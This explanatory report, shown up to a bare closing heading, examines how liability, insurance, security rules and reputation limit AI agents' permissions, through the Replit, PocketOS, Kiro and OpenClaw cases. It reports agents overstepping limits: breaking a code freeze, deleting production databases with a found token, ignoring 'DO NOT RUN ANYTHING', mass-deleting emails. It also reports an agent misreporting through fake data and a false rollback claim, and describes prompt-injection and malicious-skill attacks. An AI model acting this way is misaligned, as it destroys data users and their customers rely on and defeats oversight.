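# Liability, insurance, security rules and reputation as limits on autonomous AI agents, in ordinary companies and inside AI developers

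## How companies decide what an AI agent may do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions in software, such as running commands or changing files, with little human input between steps. It reads the result of each action and chooses the next one, sometimes for hours. A chatbot, by contrast, produces text and leaves a person to act on it. Companies use agents to repair code, answer customers and move data between systems, and the firms that train the models also use agents for AI research.

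An agent's permissions, meaning what it is technically able and allowed to do, limit the damage it can cause. They cover the systems the agent can reach, the changes it can make there, and which actions need human approval. The deployer, the company or person that puts the agent to work, sets them. Broader permissions make an agent more useful up to a point, since an agent that must keep stopping to ask gets less done. Legal liability, insurance, security policy and reputation can each act as a brake, leading a company to give an agent fewer permissions than the agent's usefulness alone would justify.

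These limits matter for more than office software. Many scenarios in which AI systems take control away from people begin inside an AI developer, a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. In these scenarios, the developer grants its agents research autonomy, meaning permission to choose, run and act on AI research with little human review of each step. The agents then build better agents faster than the staff can check them. If the prospect of a lawsuit keeps a bank from giving an agent access to its ledgers, it might also keep an AI developer from granting research autonomy. People who study the question disagree about this, and an ordinary case makes their disagreement easier to follow.

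### Permissions in practice

Suppose customers of an online shop can apply the same discount code twice at checkout, and an engineer gives the bug report to an agent. The agent searches the code for the function that handles discounts, writes a small test that reproduces the bug, changes a few lines, runs the tests again and reports what it did. For this work the agent needs only a copy of the code and a place to run it, and the shop decides whether to give it anything more.

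A company first decides which credentials to give the agent. These are the passwords, keys and tokens that a program uses to get into a system. Letting the agent use an engineer's own credentials is quick, but the agent can then open whatever the engineer can, which may include the customer database, the payment provider and the backups. A more careful company issues a separate credential that opens only the code store. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, which means that each user or program gets only the access its task requires.

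The shop also has to keep the agent's test copy apart from its production system, the live software and data that customers depend on. Wiping the order records in the test copy would set the shop back a few minutes, but the same command in production could put it out of business. In 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a company's live data. The two systems can look nearly identical from inside a working session, and may differ by only one line in a settings file. Giving the agent credentials that fail in production prevents this mistake, whereas an instruction such as "do not touch production" leaves the agent able to make it.

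For actions that fall in between, the shop can require an approval prompt, where the software shows a person what the agent is about to do and waits for a decision. Reviewers' attention runs out, and someone who has clicked "approve" on two hundred harmless commands will probably click it on a harmful one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that requiring a person to approve every action will fail in most settings, because either the reviewer will stop checking or a less careful competitor will win. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, automatic cut-offs, and systems whose changes people can reverse.

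Companies usually also set spending limits and keep logs. A cap on what the agent may spend on computing or purchases stops an agent that is stuck in a loop from running up a bill all weekend, though it doesn't prevent mistakes. A log records each command and its result, so the shop can find out afterwards what happened. The log may also matter a good deal to a court or an insurer, provided the agent lacks permission to edit it.

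How strict these limits should be depends on the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, and list the task properties that should determine how much authority an agent gets. One is reversibility, so they want stricter limits on executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external email than on drafting an email. Another is verifiability. If a deployer can easily check the result, as with formally verified code, it doesn't need to trust the agent much. They contrast this with open-ended research, which is hard to check and so requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight.

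The discount bug is one of the easier cases because tests check the fix and the engineer can restore the old code in a minute. Letting the agent release the fix to customers is riskier, since restoring the code does not undo orders already processed at the wrong price.

### How the brakes reach the person who sets permissions

In most companies, an engineer, a team lead or an IT administrator chooses an AI agent's settings, perhaps in an afternoon, and no director ever looks at them. The people who choose the settings have little direct contact with courts or insurers.

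Security policy, a company's internal rules on who and what may access its systems, limits agents most directly. The team that writes the rules usually also issues the credentials, so it doesn't have to persuade the engineer. If it blocks a tool or withholds a key, the agent's request fails. Employees can get around these controls by running the agent on a personal laptop.

Legal liability is a company's responsibility for harm under contract, negligence, or consumer and data protection law. It limits agents through the company's lawyers, who may promise a customer that only named staff will handle its data, or review a product before launch. Engineers then receive an absolute rule, such as that no agent may offer a refund. The rule is partly a guess, because it depends on the lawyers' prediction of what a court would decide.

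Insurance influences a company through whoever buys it, typically a finance or risk officer. The insurer can ask about the company's controls before it sets the premium. It can also add an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. An exclusion for AI losses leaves the company to bear them itself, which ought to make it more careful, but only if the officer who reads the policy tells the engineer who sets the agent's permissions.

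Concern for its reputation can restrain a company even when nobody has filed a claim and no contract requires it. Customers may leave, or send questionnaires about how the company controls its agents. An executive who reads about another firm's accident may order a restriction the same day. But reputation only has this effect when people hear of the harm and know whom to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay by comparing transport with social media. After a crash, blame is fairly easy to assign and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about which harms social media feeds cause, so the companies that run them have had much less reason to restrain themselves.

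### A simple decision rule

A risk-neutral firm, one that looks only at average gains and losses, can fold these pressures into a single comparison. It grants a permission if

B > s·p·L + c

where B is the yearly benefit of the permission, p is the chance per year that the agent commits a harmful act with it, L is the total loss if that happens, s is the share of the loss that the firm bears, and c is the yearly cost of safeguards and insurance premiums.

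The four limits affect the formula in different ways. Liability raises s. Insurance lowers s and adds a premium to c, while an exclusion raises s again. Security rules add spending to c in order to lower p, or to reduce L by keeping the agent away from the most valuable data. Reputational damage increases L, and the firm bears nearly all of that increase because it loses its own customers.

For example, a company might consider letting an AI agent release code fixes directly to a production system. In this invented example, p is 1%, L is $4 million and c is $15,000.

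| Yearly benefit (B) | Share borne (s) | Expected loss borne (s·p·L) | Total yearly cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $35,000 | Grant |
| $50,000 | 1 | $40,000 | $55,000 | Refuse |
| $5 million | 1 | $40,000 | $55,000 | Grant |

With a benefit of $50,000, the firm refuses the permission once s, its share of any loss, passes 0.875. At s = 0.5, half of any loss is externalised, meaning that it falls on people outside the firm. The firm grants the permission because it gains $15,000 a year on average, even though outsiders lose $20,000. It would refuse if a court made it pay for the whole loss.

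With a benefit of $5 million, full liability for a $4 million loss barely affects the firm's decision. The firm refuses only if the loss it would itself bear exceeds about $498 million, which is the benefit minus the cost of safeguards, divided by 1%. A firm worth $300 million would go bankrupt before losing that much, and other people would bear the rest of the damage. Under this rule, therefore, no lawsuit, however large, would make such a firm refuse.

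That result depends on the 1% figure. If the yearly chance of a harmful act were 50%, the same firm would refuse once its share of the loss passed roughly $10 million. Nobody knows p precisely for a new kind of agent, and p rises with the number of actions the agent takes. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a year reaches a 1% yearly risk if about one action in a million goes badly wrong. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable but takes ten times as many actions, the yearly risk stays about the same.

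The rule also ignores differences between the firm's interests and those of the engineer who sets the permissions. An engineer who would be blamed for an outage but not thanked for the hours saved will refuse permissions that the rule allows, while one with a close deadline will grant permissions that it doesn't.

### The argument from corporate caution

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms will mostly limit their agents' autonomy out of self-interest. They expect AI, as a general-purpose technology like electricity, to change the economy over decades as organisations learn to use it. They write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that in that world "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect companies to be constantly tempted to let agents do whole jobs, but think the resulting risks will act as "a natural check against ceding too much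 control". They want regulation to reinforce this check but expect it to come mostly from markets.

Applied to AI developers, the argument runs like this:

1. Agents with wide permissions make harmful mistakes often enough to matter commercially.
2. The company that deploys an agent bears a large share of the resulting loss.
3. Companies therefore widen an agent's permissions only after it has proved reliable in work where mistakes are cheap.
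4. AI developers behave like other firms in this respect.
5. So AI developers will not grant research autonomy to agents that have not proved reliable.

To support the claim about mistakes, Narayanan and Kapoor point to a gap between what AI systems can do and what they do dependably. A tool that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis looked accurate in Epic's own validation, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The problem with agents is often that a good average hides occasional terrible results. According to a notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

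Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on who bears the loss comes mainly from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which had the laxest safety culture of the group, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think poor safety helped to cause these failures. But these are only a few companies, in an industry where the harm happens on public streets and a regulator can revoke a licence. They acknowledge that meatpackers, mines and steamboat lines all raced to the bottom on safety, and kept doing so because they could push the costs onto others. In the decision rule, s was low in these industries until regulation raised it.

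They argue that organisations hand over control in stages. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down rather than give it more important work. As real-world evidence, they cite their survey of about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

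Extending the argument to takeover scenarios relies on the premise that AI developers behave like other firms, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves put little weight on it. They say that the risks of AI arise when someone deploys it, and that their case would hold even if AI research sped up without limit. In September 2025 they explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they do not expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems' design. Their view is therefore compatible with an AI developer granting a good deal of research autonomy, though such a decision would disprove the claim, if someone drew it from their reasoning, that developers will not do this.

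### The reply

The AI Futures Project takes the opposing view. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI developers automate their own research and lose control of the result. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The general objection is that they studied the most careful adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. In one survey, 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although no hospital board had voted to have them do so. When the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, its owner took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

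These examples show that people adopt AI quickly and that a public disgrace can pass without much consequence, but they show less about what companies let AI agents do. A doctor who reads a chatbot's suggestion still writes the prescription. Letting an agent write prescriptions would be a different kind of decision for a hospital, and the survey figure does not measure how many hospitals would make it.

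On research autonomy, the AI Futures Project argues in its reply that AI developers "are not heavily regulated", are exceptionally good at using AI, and can put their newest models to work at once, as they already do. Transformer's 2026 article *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* partly supports this. It reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, by then wrote some 70% to 90% of the code that went into the company's future models. But writing code under review involves much less autonomy than choosing the research.

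The limits on AI agents could be weaker in internal use, where an AI developer uses its own models for its own work, than at a bank or a shop. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) sets out the motives. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable staff, so the benefit of automating their work, B, is very large, and the first company to do it may pull further ahead with each round. With p at 1%, a benefit of $1 billion a year would outweigh any loss the company would bear below about $100 billion. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, also note that a model in internal use may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers get. Outsiders might not find out, so concern for reputation would limit the company much less. In April 2025 they wrote that governance of internal use "appears absent",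 though they acknowledged that there was very little public evidence either way about what the companies did.

However, if a research agent corrupts a month of experiments or leaks an unreleased model, the developer suffers most of the damage, so for those losses s is close to 1 and the firm has a strong reason to take care. Tomašev and colleagues point out that open-ended research is also expensive to check, and that the cost of close monitoring can make a human the cheaper choice for high-stakes tasks. A developer in a hurry could instead monitor less.

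The decision rule offers little reassurance about the worst outcomes, because a catastrophe would harm everyone and the company responsible could pay for only a small fraction of the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor concede a similar point, that a very large deployer might bring down civilisation before its bad safety record put it out of business. They treat this mainly as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

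The two sides agree more about what companies should do than about what companies will do. In their joint article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), they agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of data centres or technology companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are openly planning to automate AI research as fast as they can. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan presented the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improving AI. He argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but acknowledged that software engineering and AI research were among the first fields that had to consider how to adapt.

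The best available test is probably how AI developers respond after something goes wrong. If a developer cut its agents' permissions after a costly incident and kept them narrow while a rival did not, that would support the argument from corporate caution. If it paused for two weeks and then restored the same permissions with nothing else changed, that would support AI 2027. A developer that resumed with better safeguards would be harder to interpret. It would have accepted a higher c to keep delegating, and whether caution had limited its agents would depend on how much autonomy they got back.

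## Coding agents that deleted company data: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

Coding agents deleted live data at two small businesses, and outsiders could see what the companies involved changed afterward and whether their customers stayed. The first accident happened in July 2025 on Replit, an online service whose customers describe an app in plain language while an agent writes, tests and publishes it. Its users call this vibe coding. The second happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms.

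### Jason Lemkin's trial of Replit

Jason Lemkin is a technology investor who runs SaaStr, a community and events business for founders of software companies. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (The Register, 2025) recounts his posts about Replit. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used, at least since childhood. Three and a half days into his latest project, he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan. He expected to be paying about $8,000 a month soon, and wrote that he wasn't even mad about it.

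On 18 July, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a test result. The agent then deleted his database, having kept making changes after he declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The lost data included 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

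When Lemkin asked whether the records could be recovered, the agent replied that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore a database, and that every earlier version was gone. He tried a rollback anyway. On 19 July he reported that it had worked, and he resumed building the same day. On 20 July he attempted another freeze. He posted that nobody could enforce one on a service like Replit, and within seconds the agent broke it. He concluded that Replit was not ready for the non-technical customers it was trying to attract.

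Some press accounts, such as SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), present the fabricated reports and user data as an attempt to conceal the deletion after it happened. In The Register's account, Lemkin complained about fake data before the deletion, and his complaint was that it hid bugs. He also described, in a video, a database that the agent had filled with about 4,000 fictional people, but The Register gives no date for it.

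### What the evidence supports

Much of what people remember about the case comes from the agent's own messages. In one quoted by Fortune, the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and continued, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." In another, it wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. These messages are weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far. This conversation was angry, and Lemkin had even asked the agent to score the severity of its error out of 100.

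| Claim | Who made it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from a production database | Lemkin | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| The database covered about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies | SaaStr | SaaStr's own count |
| The agent changed code during a freeze | Lemkin | Masad acknowledged the "code freeze" complaint in general terms |
| The agent invented about 4,000 people | Lemkin | His video only |
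| Rollback could not restore the database | The agent | False, since Lemkin's rollback worked |
| The agent destroyed months of work | The agent | Doubtful, since Lemkin had been using Replit for little more than a week |
| The agent panicked | The agent | Nothing beyond its own messages |

The Stack was sceptical. It pointed out that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that "production" overstated the status of a pet project a few days old, and that Replit's quick-start guide already explained that rollback covers database changes. Without the prompts, nobody else can check what Lemkin had told the agent to leave alone. Sources also differ on what his eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr links them to the code freeze, whereas in The Register's report they seem to concern the fictional people. The Stack is also right that the project was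 small, so the case is weak evidence of how a bank would set up an agent. But Masad accepted the central fact, that an agent working on development had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible".

### Why the freeze did not hold

Lemkin declared the freeze by typing it to the agent. The model generates its next step from a text that includes the user's messages, the code, the error messages and the platform's own instructions. An instruction in that text makes some steps less likely but does not rule any out. If the model generates a command to delete a table, the surrounding software sends it to the database under some account. The database checks only whether that account may delete tables, not whether the user has declared a freeze.

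An access control, such as a read-only account, takes effect at that later point, and it still applies no matter what the model has misread or lost track of in a long session.

The difference grows as the agent does more work. Suppose an agent obeys a typed instruction on 999 of every 1,000 occasions when it could break it. Over 2,000 independent occasions, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Typing the instruction eleven times may reduce the risk on each occasion, but the risk still accumulates.

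No access control on Replit prevented the agent from changing SaaStr's live records. SaaStr wrote that the preview and live versions of its app shared one database, which it had never suspected, and that the agent could write to it directly. Deployers therefore do not always choose an agent's permissions. Lemkin was the deployer, but Replit's default settings determined the agent's permissions, for him and for every other customer with the same arrangement.

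The agent gave the false answer about rollback because it lacked documentation, not because it meant to deceive. According to TechTarget, Masad said on 20 July that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The rollback tools already existed; Replit (2025) had announced previews of saved checkpoints and a "time travel" feature in its May changelog. Lemkin later told Fortune that the same things would have happened even if he had known how often AI systems say false things, but that he would have challenged the answer about his data and found out it was wrong.

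### What Replit changed, and when

Masad promised fixes two days after the deletion. Replit released them over several weeks, but took much longer to finish applying them to its older apps.

- **21 July 2025.** Replit began testing separate development and production databases on new apps, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), which condenses the company's blog posts. Digital Watch, in *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, linked the change to the backlash.
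- **29 July 2025.** In a blog post that named Lemkin, Replit described a checkpoint system that saves the entire state of a project and can restore it. Some of this predated the accident. SaaStr called the result a strengthening of the existing system.
- **1 August 2025.** The agent gained access to Replit's documentation, and a redesigned database screen made the development and production copies easier to tell apart, as Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) records.
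- **5 September 2025.** Replit (2025) released Plan mode, in which a user and the agent draw up a list of tasks to carry out later. The company's guide, *Plan Mode*, describes it as a way to plan without changing an app's code or data.
- **8 June 2026.** Replit shut down the last of an older kind of shared database. Under the old system, copying an app had also copied its database address, so the original, the copy and the published versions of both all used the same data.

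That last date comes from Replit's *Development and production*, a guide to its current setup. The agent cannot modify the production database. It can view live data through a read-only copy, and it works on a development database that the app's users never touch. When Replit's customer publishes a new version, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production, warns of any that could remove data, and waits for approval.

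This is a full access control, but it has limits. If a column has been renamed and the customer approves publication without confirming that only the name changed, the customer will lose the column's contents. The restriction also covers only the production databases that Replit manages, and apps can use another provider's database through connection details the customer has stored with Replit. SaaStr noted that planning mode would have let it keep talking to the agent during the freeze, but wouldn't truly have enforced the freeze.

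Customers with existing apps had to wait for separate development and production databases. In a thread on Replit's forum called *Development Database?*, one user found that a database full of real customers' data was now labeled "Development Database", and another explained that Replit had added the label before separating the databases. Some customers didn't want the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who accepted the reasons for separate databases still found them "honestly a little annoying" during rapid development and asked how to go back. Other users suggested pointing the live app at the development database. These users valued the time they saved more than they feared the risk, or at least the time was easier for them to see.

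### Whether the accident cost Replit customers

Replit grew rapidly in the second half of 2025, and its figures show no sign that public embarrassment restrained it by driving customers away. TechCrunch's *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue* puts the company's annualised revenue, a yearly figure projected from recent sales, at $100 million in June, before the deletion, and $150 million in September, after it. On 10 September, less than eight weeks after the deletion, Replit (2025) announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion, nearly three times its 2023 valuation. It claimed more than 40 million users.

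Replit's next funding round came in March 2026. Bacudo (2026), in *Replit raises USD $400m, hits USD $9bn AI valuation*, reported that the company's valuation had tripled in six months. Data Phoenix's *Replit launches Agent 4 as part of its mission* reports that Replit had over 50 million users, was used by 85% of Fortune 500 companies, and was on course for $1 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year.

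These numbers come from Replit, which was raising money at the time, and they exclude people who chose another product after reading about Lemkin's database. Some of the summer's growth may also have come before 18 July, and "used by" a Fortune 500 company could mean that a single employee tried it. Still, a loss of customers large enough to change how a vendor designs its product should have shown up in Replit's revenue, which instead grew by half in about three months. The investors who looked at the books were not deterred, and SFist reported that Lemkin was still using Replit after what he called "mega improvements".

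The direct loss was small and fell mostly on Lemkin, who lost several days and a few hundred dollars in charges. CPO Magazine reported that Masad had promised him a refund and a postmortem. If the rollback had failed, SaaStr would have had to rebuild its records. Its chances of recovering the cost from Replit would have depended on their contract, and such contracts usually cap a software vendor's liability.

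The publicity led Replit, within days, to begin taking away the agent's ability to write to live databases, a change SaaStr credited to the incident. But it did not make the company more cautious about autonomy in general. The September funding announcement also introduced a new autonomous agent for enterprises. In November 2026 Replit launched Missions, in which a swarm of agents pursues a goal within a budget and boundaries that the customer sets (Replit, 2026). One suggested goal is to win a company's first ten paying enterprise customers, with the agents working out which industries and buyers to approach. In Replit's own trial, a swarm built a system for monitoring apps in two days on a budget of $3,000.

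According to the argument from corporate caution, companies will widen an agent's permissions once it has proved reliable where mistakes do little harm. Replit reached a similar result in a different way. It spent money on keeping the agent's mistakes away from live data, so that they would do less harm, and then gave agents longer and vaguer tasks.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS's customers run their whole business on its software, including reservations, payments and vehicle assignments. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while he was still waiting to hear whether the data could be saved. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the incident to Friday, 24 April 2026.

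An agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. It was running in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane described as the best model the industry sold. The agent came across two credentials that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. In a file unrelated to the job, it found a token that Railway would accept, and used it to send a single deletion request. Railway's software didn't ask for confirmation and deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

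Crane found that the volume's backups were gone too and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers were still paying for accounts missing from the restored database. Most of this damage fell on firms that had not chosen Cursor or Railway and had no say in what the agent could reach. In the decision rule's terms, PocketOS bore only a share, s, of the loss its agent caused.

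Crane also asked the agent for an explanation and published the reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands the user had not requested. The reply deserves the same caution as the messages on Replit. The evidence for the deletion doesn't depend on the reply, because Crane and Railway both published the request the agent sent.

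### The credential and the backups

PocketOS and Railway agree that the agent used PocketOS's token and that Railway hosted the data, though retellings of the case differ on both points. Crane wrote that he had created the token to add and remove web domains for PocketOS's services, and that the company had kept it in a file. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also wrote that the agent found the token on the customer's own machine. Cursor supplied the agent, and Anthropic supplied the model.

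Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why a token for managing domains could delete a database. Crane complained that none of Railway's tokens were limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single environment within a project, but that this one covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's screens hadn't made the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave a token more access than the work required.

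Abdelwahab's correction seems fair, but the narrower tokens he describes might not have saved the database. They limit where a program can act, while Crane wanted to limit what it can do there. Web domains normally point at the live version of a service, so a token for managing them would probably have needed access to production. By Railway's description, nothing would have stopped a program with that token from deleting a volume there. Of the four kinds of access Abdelwahab lists, only the last, for outside apps acting on a user's behalf, has more detailed permissions.

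Crane and Abdelwahab described the backups differently because they could see different things. Crane cited the warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab said the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, but that Railway keeps further copies offsite for every customer in case of disaster. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), reproduced a post of 27 April in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered everything. The headline claim that the agent had destroyed the data was therefore wrong. For a weekend, however, only Railway's staff could reach a recent copy, and more than 30 hours after the deletion they still couldn't tell Crane whether they would be able to recover it.

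### What Railway, Cursor and PocketOS changed

Railway changed the most. It had always given people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but there was no delay when a program made the same request directly. Railway had assumed that such a program was an ordinary script whose author intended the deletion. Abdelwahab announced that Railway would now delay direct deletions by 48 hours too, delay deleting the backups, and reconsider how customers choose the scope of a token.

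He also recommended a separate connection that Railway had built for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and wrote that with those tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent that finds another token in a file, as PocketOS's agent did, can still send commands directly. The 48-hour delay protects against this better, provided that somebody notices in time.

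Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner, and for published deadlines for recovering lost data. Abdelwahab's post includes neither. Railway's choice of an undo window isn't surprising, because a mandatory confirmation would slow down the automated scripts its customers rely on, while an undo window barely inconveniences them.

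Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was recovered. Crane quoted Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments.

PocketOS announced no new limits on its own agents. Crane's account covers the restoration work and a call to lawyers, and he addressed all his demands to vendors. He wrote that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, and he urged other Railway customers to check their tokens and keep a second copy of their data elsewhere. PocketOS could have taken both steps before April. Crane stayed with Railway, and in the post announcing the recovery he wrote that he had always loved its service and wanted to work with the company to improve its tools.

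Reputational pressure worked quickly here, but it needed a large audience. The story drew 6.5 million views on X, according to Notebookcheck, and Railway changed its deletion rule within days. By Crane's account, Railway's customers had been asking for years for tokens with tighter limits without getting them. A rental firm with a few dozen followers that lost a month of bookings might have waited much longer.

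### Whether the lesson spread

After Lemkin's own accident, his company, SaaStr, published advice that would have helped PocketOS. It told businesses to keep production and development completely separate, to start agents with minimal permissions and widen those permissions as the agents prove reliable, and to check that backups work without relying on an AI system's output. Nine months later, PocketOS had a separate staging environment and its agent was working inside it, but the separation failed because the agent could access a key to production. Railway already had an undo window, separate environments and limited tokens, but the agent used the one route where none of them applied.

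Both companies evidently knew the principle, but each found its own gap only by accident. This is roughly what one would expect if firms mainly fix the specific weakness that caused a failure. An agent that tries many ways to finish a job will find gaps that a person would have no reason to look for, and a company can't learn where they are from another company's fix.

Cursor's record suggests the same about planning modes, one of the remedies Replit adopted. Cursor's Plan Mode was supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approved its plan. In December 2025, according to Crane, a Cursor employee admitted to a critical bug in how the product enforced that limit, after an agent had deleted files and shut down running programs. The user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but kept running commands.

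## Security rules for agents: the OpenClaw restrictions and Amazon's Kiro outage

Larger companies employ security staff to find the kind of gap that PocketOS found by accident. In early 2026, staff at several technology firms had to decide what to do about OpenClaw, a free personal agent that employees were installing. Amazon, meanwhile, was disputing a Financial Times report that its coding agent, Kiro, had caused an interruption at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The two cases raised the questions of which agents a company should allow and what an approved agent should be able to access.

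### How a security department limits an agent

The bluntest control is an approved-tool list. Employees may install only what the security team has checked, and management software on their laptops blocks or reports anything else. To help companies find OpenClaw, Microsoft (2026) published ready-made searches that look through records of running programs for "openclaw", "moltbot" and "clawdbot", the names the agent has gone by. These searches find employees who installed the agent openly, but miss renamed copies and copies on computers the company doesn't manage.

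Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A script that backs up a database does the same thing every night, so an engineer can list the permissions it needs. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so the engineer has to guess, and an agent with too few permissions gets stuck. Granting too many is easier but more dangerous. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026), James Everingham, whose start-up Guild.ai helps companies manage agents, warned that an agent will pursue its goal with every permission it holds, "whether it's right or wrong".

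Microsoft also recommends giving each agent its own identity, with tokens that expire quickly. If an agent uses an employee's login, its actions are logged as the employee's, and the security team can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee. Quick expiry limits how long an exposed token can be used. The token that PocketOS's agent found in a file would probably have been useless if it had been set to expire after an hour.

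A company can require a second person to approve changes to a production system, which is usually called peer review. Unlike someone answering approval prompts while an agent works, the reviewer sees one finished change instead of many separate commands, and hasn't been watching the agent get things right, which may make a person less careful. Peer review is slow, so companies tend to keep it for changes that could hurt customers.

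### Who restricted OpenClaw, and why

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, which launched in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can read email, organise files and run commands. Users extend it with "skills", add-on code that they often get from a public registry called ClawHub.

The best-documented company restrictions come from South Korea. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reported in early February that the internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told staff, including developers, not to use OpenClaw freely at work. Kakao confirmed that it had restricted the agent on its internal network and work devices "to protect the company's information assets". As worded, the restriction does not stop employees from running OpenClaw on their own computers at home.

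The evidence for a ban at Meta is weaker. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, lists Meta among the large technology companies that banned the agent over concerns about privacy and unpredictable behaviour.

In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, also received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Some notices banned it even from personal phones on the company network, while others only required prior approval. Meanwhile, Tencent and JD.com were rolling out OpenClaw apps, and several Chinese cities were offering subsidies to companies that built on it.

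The security case against OpenClaw is that the agent can see private data, reads material from strangers, and can send messages out, a combination that one researcher quoted in the Bloomberg report called a "lethal trifecta". In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent may follow them as if its owner had written them.

Attackers can also get in through skills, and Microsoft described how such an attack could work. An attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, and a developer or the agent itself installs it. The skill reads the agent's saved tokens and standing instructions. The attacker then uses the tokens through ordinary channels, where the activity looks like legitimate automation, and adds a scheduled task to keep access after a restart. Microsoft concluded that OpenClaw did not belong on a standard work computer and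 that most organisations might do best not to deploy it. It advised those that did to use a separate machine, dedicated accounts and no sensitive data, and to be ready to wipe everything. Microsoft sells the monitoring products it recommends, but its argument doesn't depend on them.

OpenClaw could also do damage without an attacker. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) recounts that Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment work at Meta, asked it to review her emails and recommend which to delete. The agent started deleting them in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and wrote, in a post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), that she "had to RUN" to the computer it was running on.

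### Whether the restrictions lasted

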